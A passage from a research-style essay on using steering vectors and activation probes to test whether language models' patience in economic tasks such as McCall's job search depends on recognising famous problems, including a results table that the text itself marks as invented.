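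Both vectors changed some models' decisions but had little effect on others. In the published example, the risk vector moved Phi 4's δ over a wide range, up to about 0.85, but left Gemma 3's δ unchanged at every strength. Neither vector clearly worked better than the other, so the experiment did not show which of the two concepts the models' decisions depended on.

Cook and colleagues note that even 0.85 is lower than they would expect from people. Because this δ is daily, $100 in 30 days would be worth about 76 cents today. In the worked job-search example, a δ of 0.85 gives a reservation wage of $98, compared with $114 for a perfectly patient worker.

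Phi 4's δ may have changed for reasons other than patience. Greater willingness to gamble on a better offer would also raise δ, because the formula assumes indifference to risk. A vector that merely lowered the logit for "yes", the answer that accepts an offer, would raise it too. Researchers could check for this second effect by asking half of the time whether the worker should reject the offer, so that "yes" means waiting.

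Gemma 3's steady δ does not prove that its patience is fixed, since the vector may have missed whatever controls its choices. Cook and colleagues suspect that models represent some preferences too diffusely for a vector to capture. The patching results for larger Qwen3 models fit this suspicion, but they come from a different model family and a different task.

Steering worked better in the dictator game. The researchers built the steering vector entirely from prompts about the currency trade, yet it changed offers considerably in the original game. Even Gemma 3, which normally offered nothing, made more equal offers when they applied the vector at extreme strengths. A vector built from one story can therefore affect choices in another, and a vector for recognition would need to do the same.

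### Risk and time on the same axis

Leng and Nguyen give a possible reason why the two job-search vectors were hard to tell apart. They used prompts that elicit risk-averse and risk-seeking answers to find a direction in the activations of several current models. The models' positions along it predicted their choices between lotteries. Pushing a model along this direction towards risk seeking also lowered its implied discount rate, and pushing it towards risk aversion raised the rate. The effect on dictator-game offers was weak and varied between models.

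Leng and Nguyen found that more risk-averse models were less patient, whereas they say that more risk-averse people tend to be more patient. One explanation is that models treat a delayed payment as one that might not arrive. A less risk-averse model would then seem more patient even if its time preference had not changed.

An experiment could test this by making the risk explicit. In one version of the question, the model chooses between $100 now and $120 in a year, both guaranteed by a bank. In the other, the later payment has a stated 10% chance of never arriving. If steering the model towards risk seeking makes it much more willing to wait in the second version but not in the first, the direction mostly represents risk. If the effect is similar in both, the model may represent risk and delay together. Until an experiment separates risk from delay, a change in δ under steering is weak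 evidence about patience alone.

### Suppressing recognition

The steering vectors in these three studies represent preferences, so changing them cannot show how much a preference depends on knowledge. To show that, a researcher would need a direction that represents whether the model recognises a canonical problem.

Recognition may be easier to find than patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues point out that current methods suit concepts with two clear sides, such as whether a model refuses a request. Recognition fits this description, since a model either identifies a problem or does not. They also probed the same model for whether a chain of arithmetic steps contained an error, and the probe was about 95% accurate in layers 19 to 31. Like recognition, this concerns the state of the task rather than a preference.

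The researcher could start with pairs of problems that tell similar stories, where the model recognises only one problem in each pair. For example, one pair could be a standard dictator game and a version with unusual rules, and another could be a question from the Kirby questionnaire and an unfamiliar question about money and dates. The recognition direction r is the average activation for the recognised problems minus the average for the others, scaled to a length of 1. The pairs should not include McCall's problem, because if a direction built from other problems also predicts when the model recognises McCall's, it cannot simply represent jobs and wages.

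The next step is to run the job search and remove the signal of recognition from the activations h:

h′ = h − (h·r − m) × r

The product h·r measures how strongly the activations point in the recognition direction, and m is the average of h·r for problems the model does not recognise. If h·r is 7 for McCall's problem and m is 2, the formula subtracts 5 units. Removing all 7 would put the model in a state that neither recognised nor unrecognised problems normally produce.

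The researcher would then measure recognition, competence and δ. Suppressing a random direction by the same amount would show how much any disturbance of this size changes the answers. Running the obscure version of the job search as well would show whether the suppression affects patience when there is nothing to recognise. These results are invented:

| | Unchanged model | Recognition suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
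|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that identify McCall's problem | 90% | 10% | 89% |
| Correct answers at a stated interest rate | 97% | 96% | 97% |
| δ in McCall's problem | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| δ in the obscure problem | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Suppressing recognition lowers δ by 0.14 in McCall's problem and by 0.01 in the obscure one, so the estimated knowledge effect is 0.13. Competence hardly changes, which makes it unlikely that the model has just become worse at arithmetic. The McCall prompt has the same wording in every column, so the result cannot come from different norms about jobs and assets, which are a possible explanation when the researcher changes the story.

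The case would be stronger if adding the recognition direction to a disguised prompt that the model does not normally identify moved δ towards its value in the job story. If suppressing the direction lowers δ but adding it leaves δ unchanged, the suppression may have damaged something else that the choice depends on.

### Directions that mix concepts

The recognition direction could easily capture something other than recognition. Famous problems tend to be tidier and more mathematical than obscure ones, and a model may process them more like exam questions. Suppressing the direction could then make the model less careful, and so change δ without affecting recall. The steering vector for the dictator game has a similar weakness. One prompt in each pair described the model as something like "a rationally optimizing agent", and the other described it as fair. The first phrase suggests self-interest,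 but it also comes from economics textbooks, so the vector may have strengthened the model's use of theory as well as changing its preference.

Checking whether two directions are perpendicular cannot rule out this kind of mixing. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the probe directions for arithmetic errors and for time were nearly perpendicular, which suggests that they represent separate things. Yet at several layers the time probe could also detect errors better than chance. Suppressing one of the directions for recognition and patience could therefore still affect the other, even if they were perpendicular.

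A probe can be highly accurate without yielding a useful vector. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first read the activations at a line break that was the same in every prompt. Their probe was about 93% accurate there, but they later described the resulting vector as little more than noise. Reading at the last fragment of the answer's text gave a vector more than ten times as long. A failed attempt to suppress recognition might therefore mean only that the researcher read the activations in the wrong place.

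The researcher also has to decide which layers to change and how strongly. Trying many settings and reporting the one with the largest effect on δ would exaggerate the knowledge effect. A better method would be to choose the setting that most reduces how often the model identifies other famous problems, and only then measure δ in McCall's problem.

As with unlearning, the model might stop naming McCall but still use his solution. New probes in later layers could show whether the information is still there. If the model could still state the reservation wage equation, a δ that stayed at 0.80 would not show that knowledge is irrelevant.

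Suppressing recognition would also leave in place general financial knowledge, such as a remembered interest rate. Removing that knowledge might reveal what the model would choose without it, but could also stop the model from using a rate stated in the prompt. That knowledge and the model's competence may depend on the same components, in which case suppression could not remove one and keep the other.

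A suitable model is also hard to find, because it would have to recognise McCall's problem and already have a stable δ. Qwen3-4B and Phi 4 made choices that were too unstable for this. Gemma 3 had more consistent thresholds, and although it did not respond to the risk vector, it might still respond to a recognition vector. The leading commercial models may be steadier, but only their developers can change their activations.
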